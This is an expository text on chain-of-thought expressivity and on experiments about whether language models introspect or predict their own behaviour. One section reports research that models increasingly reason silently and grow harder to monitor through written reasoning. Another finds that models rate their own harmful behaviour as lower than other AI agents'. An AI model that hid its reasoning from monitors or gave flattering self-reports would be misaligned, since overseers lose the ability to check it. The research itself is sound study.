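A *chain of thought* consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a network with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to T·L layers of computation in sequence. With 48 layers and 1,000 tokens, the maximum is 48,000 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this adds to the problems a transformer can solve. Let CoT(t(n)) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. Let TIME(t(n)) be the class that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in time proportional to t(n). Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

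TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

A transformer can simulate at least one step of a Turing machine with each step it writes. Later work has refined parts of this result, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects the current results.

| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0, the class that also contains everything a single pass can do |
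| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the shell game |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can compute |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves a read-and-write head along a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, giving its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The text contains no copy of the tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol now under the head. It adds up the past moves to locate the head, finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads the symbol written then.

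Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at step i the network has x/i instead of the head position x, and the same position has a different value at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by forming the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescaling it to length one, which removes the dependence on i. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when the two positions are equal, so an attention head can use them as query and key. The head position is in the activations but not in the tokens, so even this construction relies on the cache as well as the text.

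Their proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer theorem that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought is unlimited. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth with T written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations and evaluating circuits, especially for networks with few layers.

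These theorems concern the best possible weights, but trained models track states much less reliably. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on tasks that amount to following variables through a long program. The models did well when the program only set variables or gave them new values. When it added to a variable or swapped two variables, accuracy fell sharply as the program grew longer, to almost zero on the hardest tasks.

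In terms of computational power, a transformer can make up for its lack of repetition by rereading the text it writes. Writing tokens gives it more sequential steps, but the tokens give it little access to its earlier states. It can read those states through the cache, which does not add steps.

### Rereading words and reading states

A token can carry far less information than the residual stream. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. These sizes are illustrative, and a network will not use all of that room. A token also doesn't show how close the decision was, and with random sampling it may not even be the one the network gave the highest probability.

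A model's accurate report of an earlier step doesn't prove that it read its cached internal states. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin" and later says that it got to Austin by way of Texas, it may be reading its own sentence, which Lindsey's internality criterion rules out. If it answers only "Austin" and then mentions Texas, the report might come from the cached state representing Texas or from a guess. Because the text alone can't show which, some experimenters alter the cached states and leave the words unchanged.

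Anyone with the text and a copy of the model can recompute all the cached states, unless somebody tampered with the original run, so even these states are not private to the model.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Rereading can reveal only the steps that a model has written, and recent models can do much more without writing than earlier ones could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models for this ability before their release. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student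 about 40 minutes. The models that AISI had tested earlier reached 6 minutes at most. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people and do not count steps inside the network.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that unwritten reasoning improved as the base model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call their measures imperfect proxies.

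*OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that its models can think for longer before writing each token, which may alter the grid. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the company's use of "recurrent depth", which means running the same layers several times within one pass. The post also reports that OpenAI says this did not cause the drop in Astra's monitorability.

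A 24-layer stack that runs four times is like a 96-layer stack with repeating weights. On the second run, layer 1 can read layer 24's output from the first run, both at its own position and at earlier ones. Only the last run's final output still has to be passed on as a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. In practice, loops do not necessarily replace written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that changing the number of loops in the Ouro family of models had little effect on how much they wrote on most tasks.

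A model that solves a 40-minute problem silently has no written steps to reread. If someone then asks how it found the answer, it can draw on the cached states, solve the problem again in writing, or describe how people usually solve such problems. Only the cached states would give it information about the original computation.

### Whether training would reward self-monitoring

A network that could read its earlier states might still not learn to monitor itself with them. One objection to introspection in language models is that training gives them no reason to learn this. In the first and longest stage, *pretraining*, a network learns to predict text that people wrote. Its own activations are weak evidence about those people, so a good model of human authors should help it more than a good model of itself. Training on the many descriptions of introspection in that text rewards only imitation.

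The later stages of training, called *post-training*, may seem no more likely than the earlier ones to teach a model to monitor itself. Training on human ratings rewards answers that people like. Training on problems with checkable answers could reward a model for noticing that an attempt is going badly, but the model can notice this by rereading the attempt, as it would somebody else's. Even if training did reward some kind of self-monitoring, the model might learn only a specialised trick. Researchers could probably train a network to count the positions at which they had duplicated its residual stream, but there would be no reason to expect it to report anything else about itself.

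Against this, even the prediction of human text rewards some sensitivity to internal states, because it rewards *calibration*. A network is calibrated if the things to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. The training penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Suppose that a network's recall of facts is strong half the time and weak half the time, and that the recalled fact is right in 90% of the strong cases and 40% of the weak ones. Consider only the penalty for judging whether the recalled fact is right:

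- If the network always gives the recalled fact 65%, the average penalty is about 0.65.
- If it gives 90% when recall is strong and 40% when recall is weak, the average penalty is about 0.50.

So training favours layers that respond to the strength of recall, which is a property of the network and not of the author. But a weakly recalled fact may give its token a lower score without any layer representing the recall as weak. The network may also estimate from the question how obscure the subject is. Neither mechanism would meet the second-order condition that Singh and colleagues set for introspection.

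*Consistency* is a reason to reuse earlier internal states mainly in post-training, when a model learns from text it has produced itself. In a human transcript of the number game, the hidden number was in someone else's head, and the network can only infer it from the answers. When the model plays the game itself and training rewards consistent answers, it benefits from storing a number in its activations and looking it up again. This would be a use of an earlier internal state, though looking up a number is not the same as representing that one has a number in mind.

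Post-training can also reward a model for admitting that it does not know something. When it should do so depends on what that particular model has learned, so human text cannot fully teach it. Such training could lead later layers to turn a confidence signal into a decision to answer or decline. Lindsey has suggested a more general mechanism that detects activations unusual for their context.

The point about rereading also applies less as models do more of their work without writing it out, because a model cannot find a mistake in its written attempt if it made the mistake in a step it never wrote. None of these replies gives a reason to expect one general faculty of introspection, and they fit a collection of separate abilities at least as well. They also differ on when the effects should appear. A reward for calibration should already affect a model that has only been pretrained, whereas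 abilities that depend on a model's own text should appear only after post-training.

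## Experiments on whether models predict their own outputs better than other models do

Of the things a model might predict about itself, its answers are the easiest to check, because an experimenter can ask for the prediction in one conversation and the answer in another. But an accurate prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge if others could make it too. For example, anyone could predict that a model will name Paris as the capital of France. Researchers therefore compare the model's predictions with those of an outsider, usually another model that they have trained on examples of the first model's behaviour.

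### The cross-prediction design

The standard version of this comparison comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) and requires two models, A and B.

1. The experimenters ask A many ordinary questions and record its answers.
2. They turn each question into a hypothetical one about some property of the answer, and fine-tune A to reply correctly.
3. They fine-tune B on the same number and mix of examples, all of them about A.
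4. They test both models on datasets that neither saw in training. A's advantage is its accuracy about itself minus B's accuracy about A.

If A relied only on what the examples teach, B should do as well, because B had the same examples. (Fine-tuning changes A's answers slightly, so the researchers trained B on A's answers after the change, which if anything helps B.)

One of their questions was "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", to which the model answered "Togo". The hypothetical version asks for the second character of the response, which is "o". The researchers ask about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just name a country. The list also has no single right continuation, since Mali and Cuba fit the four-letter pattern as well as Togo does. If B would itself continue with "Mali", and its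 training never revealed how A continues this list, B may well predict "a".

The model has to give the letter without first writing "Togo" or any other working. It must identify the country and recall its spelling before it produces its first token, so the depth budget applies.

Binder and colleagues used 12 datasets, six for training and six for testing, and about 30,000 training examples. On the test datasets, training improved self-prediction considerably:

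| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Before training on self-prediction, the models scored about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply to that type of question, so they showed hardly any ability to predict their own answers. Even after training, they described only about half of their answers correctly.

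Llama predicted its own outputs more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also predicted their own outputs better than other models did. Models trained to predict themselves were also better calibrated. When a model gave different answers on different runs, its predictions matched the proportions of those answers more closely than another model's predictions did.

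A further experiment tested whether model A had merely memorised a description of itself. After A had learned to predict itself, the researchers fine-tuned it on another model's answers to one group of questions, which also changed its answers to questions outside that group. A received no new facts about its own behaviour, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour rather than the old behaviour that a memorised description would have recorded.

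The ability was narrow, however. Trained GPT-4o could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the third word of its output, and models also failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. These failures would be expected if a model has to make its prediction in a single pass, because it normally needs at least three passes to reach its third word. Self-prediction training also did not improve performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

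### Similar models predict each other

A could beat B without knowing anything about itself as such. Suppose that each model simply answers the question for itself and describes the result. Let s be the share of items on which a model describes its own answer correctly, and let q be the share on which B's answer has the same property as A's. Ignoring lucky errors,

A's accuracy about A ≈ s

B's accuracy about A ≈ s·q

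A's advantage ≈ s·(1 − q)

If s is 0.5 and q is 0.66, the advantage is 17 points, the same as the one between Llama and GPT-4o. These values are illustrative, since nobody measured s or q, and training B on A's answers may have raised B's score in other ways. The advantage should shrink as the two models become more alike and disappear if they give all the same answers.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) centred its test on the similarity between models. It compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers from which their training started, so they were about as similar as two separately trained models can be.

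The test used pairs of sentences of which one is grammatical and the other is not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". It measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the verbal measure, M, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was better English, using eight wordings of the question, and compared the probabilities it gave to the replies "1" and "2". If models can introspect, a model's M should follow its own D more closely than it follows the D of a nearly identical model.

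On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, M followed a twin's D about as well as the model's own. Only the D of unrelated models correlated significantly less with M, and the difference was just 0.03. Even within a single model, the correlation between M and D never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, models had to choose the better next word in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences, and the results showed the same pattern.

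Song and colleagues looked for a bonus for self-pairs beyond what similarity predicts. But the lack of such a bonus doesn't by itself show that models fail to read their own probabilities. If M were simply a noisy reading of the model's own D, then for any other model B

corr(M of A, D of B) = corr(M of A, D of A) × corr(D of A, D of B)

and the pairing of A with itself would lie on the same line as all the others, with no bonus. The data departed from this line, though. Once the researchers had adjusted for similarity, pairs of unrelated models, and of models from the same family, did slightly *better* than self-pairs, by about 0.05 in the grammar experiment. This is what one would expect if verbal judgements draw on a knowledge of English that all the models share. A model has all its quirks in common with itself, which makes it maximally similar to itself, but the quirks don't show up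 in what it says about the sentences.

The finding is also narrower than the paper's title. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it well without consulting its own probabilities. None of the models was trained to predict itself, and in Binder and colleagues' experiments, models without such training did little better than guessing. The two papers therefore agree about these models but disagree about whether the advantage after training reflects anything more than A resembling itself more than B does.

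### Guessing the sampling temperature

The temperature setting seemed to offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot have learned its current value in training. Gemini 1.0 Pro, running at a temperature of 0.5, reasoned that its responses had been consistent and accurate and correctly concluded that the setting was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan count this case as minimal introspection. At a temperature of 1.5, the model produced a rambling paragraph in which it denied having a temperature parameter.

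Song, Mahowald and Hu returned to this case with the philosopher Harvey Lederman in the paper that proposed the stricter definition of introspection. They had four GPT and Gemini models write one sentence and then estimate their own temperature from it. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and asked for a sentence that was factual, crazy or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, because they based their answers on the style the experimenters had asked for.

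In a second study, the same four models judged sentences written at the lowest and highest temperature settings. Each sentence was judged by the model that had just written it, by the same model in a new conversation, or by a different model. The writer did no better than the other judges, but none of them beat chance, so the comparison gives little information about which has better access. The results do show that the minimal example of introspection fails when the style of the text no longer varies with the temperature.

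Sampling temperature is also unusually hard for a transformer to infer, because no activation contains it. The only private clue would be that the model had assigned low probability to some of the words in the text. A model that reads its own sentence in a new conversation has almost the same clue, and that didn't help either. Failure to infer temperature is therefore only weak evidence about whether models can report states that are in the residual stream.

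### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, argue that newer models predict themselves better than others can even without special training. (The π in the title is the usual symbol for a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions.) Their benchmark has four tasks, and the model may not reason in writing when it makes a prediction:

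- predict a particular word of its own answer to a creative writing question;
- predict how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
- recognise which of several paraphrased questions led to a given answer of its own;
- write clues to a secret word from which a new copy of itself can guess the word.

Across the tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, so they had much less information about it than B has in the cross-prediction design. The researchers also did not adjust for similarity, which matters more here because they kept only the 196 of their 750 generated dilemmas on which three judge models disagreed most strongly. Models tend to give different answers to such dilemmas, so q is low, and the formula above then gives a large self-advantage even if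 every model predicts by giving its own answer.

For each dilemma, GPT-5.2 gave three sets of probabilities for the two options: an immediate verdict, a prediction of its verdict after careful reasoning, and the verdict it reached after reasoning. The prediction was considerably closer to the reasoned verdict than the immediate verdict was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned how deliberation generally changes people's verdicts, for example by making them less extreme. Asking GPT-5.2 how another careful reasoner would decide might have produced the same shift.

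The researchers also looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They converted the intermediate states at each layer into scores for the two options, and compared the scores from the immediate verdict with those from the prediction. In one example, the two runs diverged at layer 60, close to the end of the network. At that layer, the last token's attention was spread more widely in the prediction run, and its attention to itself was 0.008, compared with 0.059 in the immediate run. Copying the prediction run's attention pattern into the immediate run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the options. The researchers call this mechanism "attention diffusion", and they found the wider spread consistently across the dilemmas.

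This intervention shows that the attention pattern affects the verdict, but not that the pattern is related to self-prediction. The prediction prompt had longer instructions than the other prompt, which alone would tend to spread attention over more tokens. The comparison lacks a control prompt of the same length about somebody else's verdict. More than three quarters of the shift also remains unexplained.

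In a third experiment, Naphade and colleagues tested whether models could learn to predict their own outputs from ordinary training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary labels. The model became better at naming the label when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had never trained on such questions. But for this test they allowed it to output only the 50 labels. Training had linked each question to a label, so the model might have chosen that label whatever it was asked about the question.

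### Tests on current models

Later studies in 2026 mostly found no privileged access, although they often tested different questions from Binder and colleagues. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict how often they behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer in a certain school subject when the user objects. It covered nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and scored predictions by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations.

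| Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, averaged, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The last figure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because averaging many predictions removes noise that a single prediction contains. In a direct comparison that avoids this problem, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02. The frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones. The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. Models put their own rates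 of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

For questions about which subjects a model finds hard, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could hardly have helped. It had more room to help in some tests of models working as agents, where the figure was as high as 97%. But the questions in those tests gave only the opening of a long interaction, so the models' failure may reflect the difficulty of forecasting as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

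Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the cross-prediction design, but showed the model its own earlier response and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would have changed it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on facts about themselves and on facts about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is the closest test of the original claim among the newer studies, but both models are small, and Binder and colleagues got their weakest self-predictions from the least capable of their models.

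Much larger models also mispredict the effects of such edits. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading statement into an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models predicted that the insertion would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a programming task would call one of certain built-in functions. Its reasoning was that `max()` was the usual choice, which describes what a typical programmer would write, but only one of its five solutions called any of the functions.

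Reinforcement learning on such questions improved self-prediction in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks not used in training. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as better prediction of behaviour and do not take it as evidence that the models gained special access to the causes of their behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence for privileged access, using explanations instead of direct predictions. An outside model predicted how a target model would respond to altered questions, given an explanation of the target's original answer. The target's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some targets had a hidden reasoning trace to draw on, but the Gemma 3 models had none and showed the same advantage. However, the other explainers all came from different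 model families, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with an explainer closely related to the target. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from self-knowledge.

### Three explanations of a self-advantage

If the advantage that Binder and colleagues found is real and would also appear in larger models, *self-simulation* could explain it, as they suggest. In the example, a state for "Togo" would form somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers would turn it into "o". Self-simulation fits most of their findings. It would explain why the predictions follow changes in behaviour, since the same weights produce both, and why they fail when the answer needs more than one pass.

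Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts. Suppose A sorts choices by a particular notion of risk. A can then easily learn facts about its choices because it already has that notion, while B has to approximate it with its own notions. A would have an advantage even on questions whose answers it does not compute while predicting. On this account, too, the results do not show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

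A *distinct self-model* is the explanation closest to self-knowledge in the ordinary sense. The model would store a representation of its own tendencies and use it when asked about them. It could then answer questions about rates, which self-simulation can't do well because no single pass contains a rate. The representation could also be wrong or out of date without affecting the model's behaviour.

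In fine-tuning experiments reported in *Strangers to Themselves*, models trained on records of their own rates became better at stating those rates, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their statements partly described the models as they were before training. Training on single answers improved predictions of single answers but not of rates. *Strangers to Themselves* interprets these results to mean that fine-tuning can connect an output to something already present in the forward pass, but can only store a rate as a fact to look up. By a broad definition, such a stored fact is a self-model, though a very small one that does not update when the model changes.

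Several observations would separate the three explanations more directly.

- *Changing the answer during the prediction.* While the model works out the second letter, an experimenter could patch the state for "Togo" with the state for "Mali". Self-simulation predicts that the reply changes from "o" to "a". If the model looks up a stored fact about itself, the reply should stay the same.
- *Comparing the model with a close relative.* The outsider could be a copy of A whose answers the experimenters have changed by brief further training. It would have nearly all of A's concepts. If shared concepts explain the advantage, this copy should learn to predict A almost as well as A does. If self-simulation explains it, the copy should fall behind on the questions that it now answers differently.
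- *Damaging the self-model.* If a distinct self-model exists, it should be possible to find components whose removal spoils the model's predictions about itself, but leaves its answers and its predictions about other models intact.

The evidence favours self-simulation for single short answers, mainly because, in one experiment, a model's predictions changed to match its changed behaviour. But this evidence is indirect, and Binder and colleagues did not set out to identify the mechanism. Shared concepts may well contribute too, since none of the other models used as predictors was a near-copy of the target.

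Whether self-simulation would count as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues grant that it meets their condition of privileged access, but say it does not meet their condition of second-order computation. The network needs to represent Togo, but not as its own answer. One could test this by asking for the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, without mentioning the model's response. If the model does equally well, the words "your response" in the original question make no difference to its performance.

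Under the stricter definition by Song and colleagues, which allows the outsider as much computation as the model, A's self-prediction may not even count as privileged access. They rule out temperature reports because an outsider could prompt the model and judge the text. By the same reasoning, an outsider allowed to run A can ask it for the next country and read off the second letter. That takes no training and about as much computation as the self-prediction, and it is always correct if A's answers don't vary from run to run. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, which is consistent only if the outsider may study A's past answers but may not ask A the question.

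## Whether models can explain how they reached an answer

A model can predict its own answer by computing it, but the answer does not show how the model reached it, because many different procedures lead to the same answer. Explanations are also harder to check than predictions, since the experimenter needs independent knowledge of what the network did. Experimenters can get this knowledge by tracing the computation, training a known rule into the model, or changing part of the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

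### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas prompt also traced "calc: 36+59=" and found that Haiku uses a different procedure. They worked out what each feature responds to by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

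1. At the tokens for 36 and 59, some features represent the last digit and others the approximate size of the number.
2. Attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, where the network has to produce the answer.
3. On one path, the last digits 6 and 9 together activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. This feature activates others for "the sum ends in 5".
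4. On a parallel path, "something near 36" and "something near 60" together activate features for "the sum is near 92".
5. The two paths combine. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Carrying could also have produced this answer, since 39 + 59 is 98. There is better evidence against carrying: suppressing the last digit left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the estimate left the last-digit path intact. In the school method, the tens depend on the sum of the last digits. The description is only approximate, because suppressing the final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning would give 92.

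In a separate conversation, Haiku gave "95" as a one-word answer to the same sum, and the researchers asked how it had reached that answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The circuit that produced "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but have to develop their own methods for doing it internally.

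Haiku's explanation is right that 6 and 9 were combined, but a textbook would give the same explanation, and nothing indicates that Haiku's depended on the circuit. The feedforward design does not account for the mistake, because the features for the last digit and the estimate were active before Haiku wrote "95", and higher layers at later positions could have read their effects from the key-value cache. Haiku had apparently not learned in training to use them to explain its answer. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because people often use it to ask for a justification rather than an account of the steps that produced the answer.

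This result covers a single sum in one small model, and the method captures only part of the computation. Other studies describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating the helix with a "Clock" algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions. Some of these accounts may describe the same mechanism in different terms, but some of the models may add differently, in which case an explanation that is false for Haiku could be closer to the truth for another model.

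### Reporting preferences learned from choices

Training a known rule into a model avoids the need to trace a circuit. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, introduced the design behind the experiment with Gregor Samsa and his washing machine. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

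score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area (invented figures), he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. Again, the training examples contained only the choices.

After training, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per character and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model to decide as a character, such as Macbeth, but to state only how heavily it weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

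The models could not have produced this result by inferring their preferences from their own choices, because no conversation contained both. Common sense would not have helped either, because the weights were random and a model was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

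Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their decision weights. They showed each model the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest recorded correlation for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80. The training also helped with characters the models had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where they had to rely on their own assumptions. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

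The improvement on new characters is harder to interpret, because common sense is a good guide in this case. A model's assumptions about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal come from general knowledge, so another model with the same training might report much the same weights. The experiment compared each model only with itself before the training.

Even for the random weights, a stored fact could explain the accurate reports. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach a model that Macbeth likes high ceilings, much as reading his biography would. The model could then use this fact both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models introspect, and they grant that the fine-tuning may have produced accurate reports as a side effect. Singh and colleagues also distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring in real time. A report based on a stored fact would stay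 the same even when the model chose a condo only because it was listed first.

The experiment with Gregor Samsa complicates this explanation a little. Early in training, that model already chose according to the preferences but could hardly state them, so a model can act on a preference without having it in a form it can report. But this does not show what the later, accurate reports depended on. An experimenter could test this by altering the internal state that carries a preference during a choice and checking whether the stated weight changes too.

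### Naming a policy learned in fine-tuning

Models can also describe broader tendencies that they acquired from examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour but did not describe it, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the settings with open models.

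- *Risky decisions.* The model learns to prefer, for instance, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The researchers then ask whether it prefers risk or safety.
- *Insecure code.* The model learns to write programs with security flaws. One question is "Do you write secure or insecure code?"
- *A word game.* The model learns to lead a conversation so that the other person utters a secret word, such as "ring", while never using the word itself. It then has to pick from a list the word that it wants the user to say.

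Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to the network is enough. They trained a change to a single matrix W in one layer, and limited it to what is called rank one, so that an input x produces

Wx + (a · x) b

where a and b are vectors that training chooses. Such a change can only add more or less of one fixed vector, b, to the layer's output. It was still enough for the model to describe its tendency correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about two secret words. Changing all layers, with far more freedom, gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. A constant steering vector, added with no change to the weights, did about as well.

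Lindsey cites a similar steering result for risk by Wang and colleagues (2025), and infers that models can describe their own tendencies partly through an introspective mechanism. But a vector for risk may only make the model more likely to choose risky options and to use the word "risk" in its answers. The model would then describe itself correctly without representing anything about itself. Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes this kind of direct translation from an internal state into words. One could test this explanation by asking the steered model whether someone else prefers risk or safety. If it answers "risk" again, the vector's effect is not specific to how the model describes itself.

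The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and swapping them between the two settings produced correct self-descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for separate contexts. The result shows that fine-tuning adds something specific to each subject. The network could still have had a general mechanism for reading such vectors before fine-tuning, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

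These reports describe the model's dispositions, not its current processing. A vector that is the same on every prompt contains no information about how the model reached a particular answer. A model that truthfully describes itself as risk-seeking may have chosen a particular lottery because it misread the odds. The researchers had also just trained one strong tendency into the model. For behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained, *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to what they did.

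### Training models on explanations of their own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to explain particular computations, using three kinds of question that interpretability experiments had already answered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this approach "introspective interpretability".

- *What does this feature respond to?* The researchers insert a direction from the network's residual stream at the embedding layer, as if it were a token, and ask which inputs activate it. If these are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is "city names".
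- *What would a change to the activations do?* The model has to predict whether patching an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" would change the answer, and to what.
- *Did this part of the prompt matter?* A multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model has to predict what its answer would be without the hint.

As in the cross-prediction experiments, the researchers also trained other models to explain the same target. The table gives the results for features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score measures agreement with reference descriptions of features not in the training set. The second measures how well a description predicts where a whole activation vector, rather than a single feature, shows up in text.

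| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Single features (0 to 100) | Whole activations (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map between the two models' activations trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
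| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

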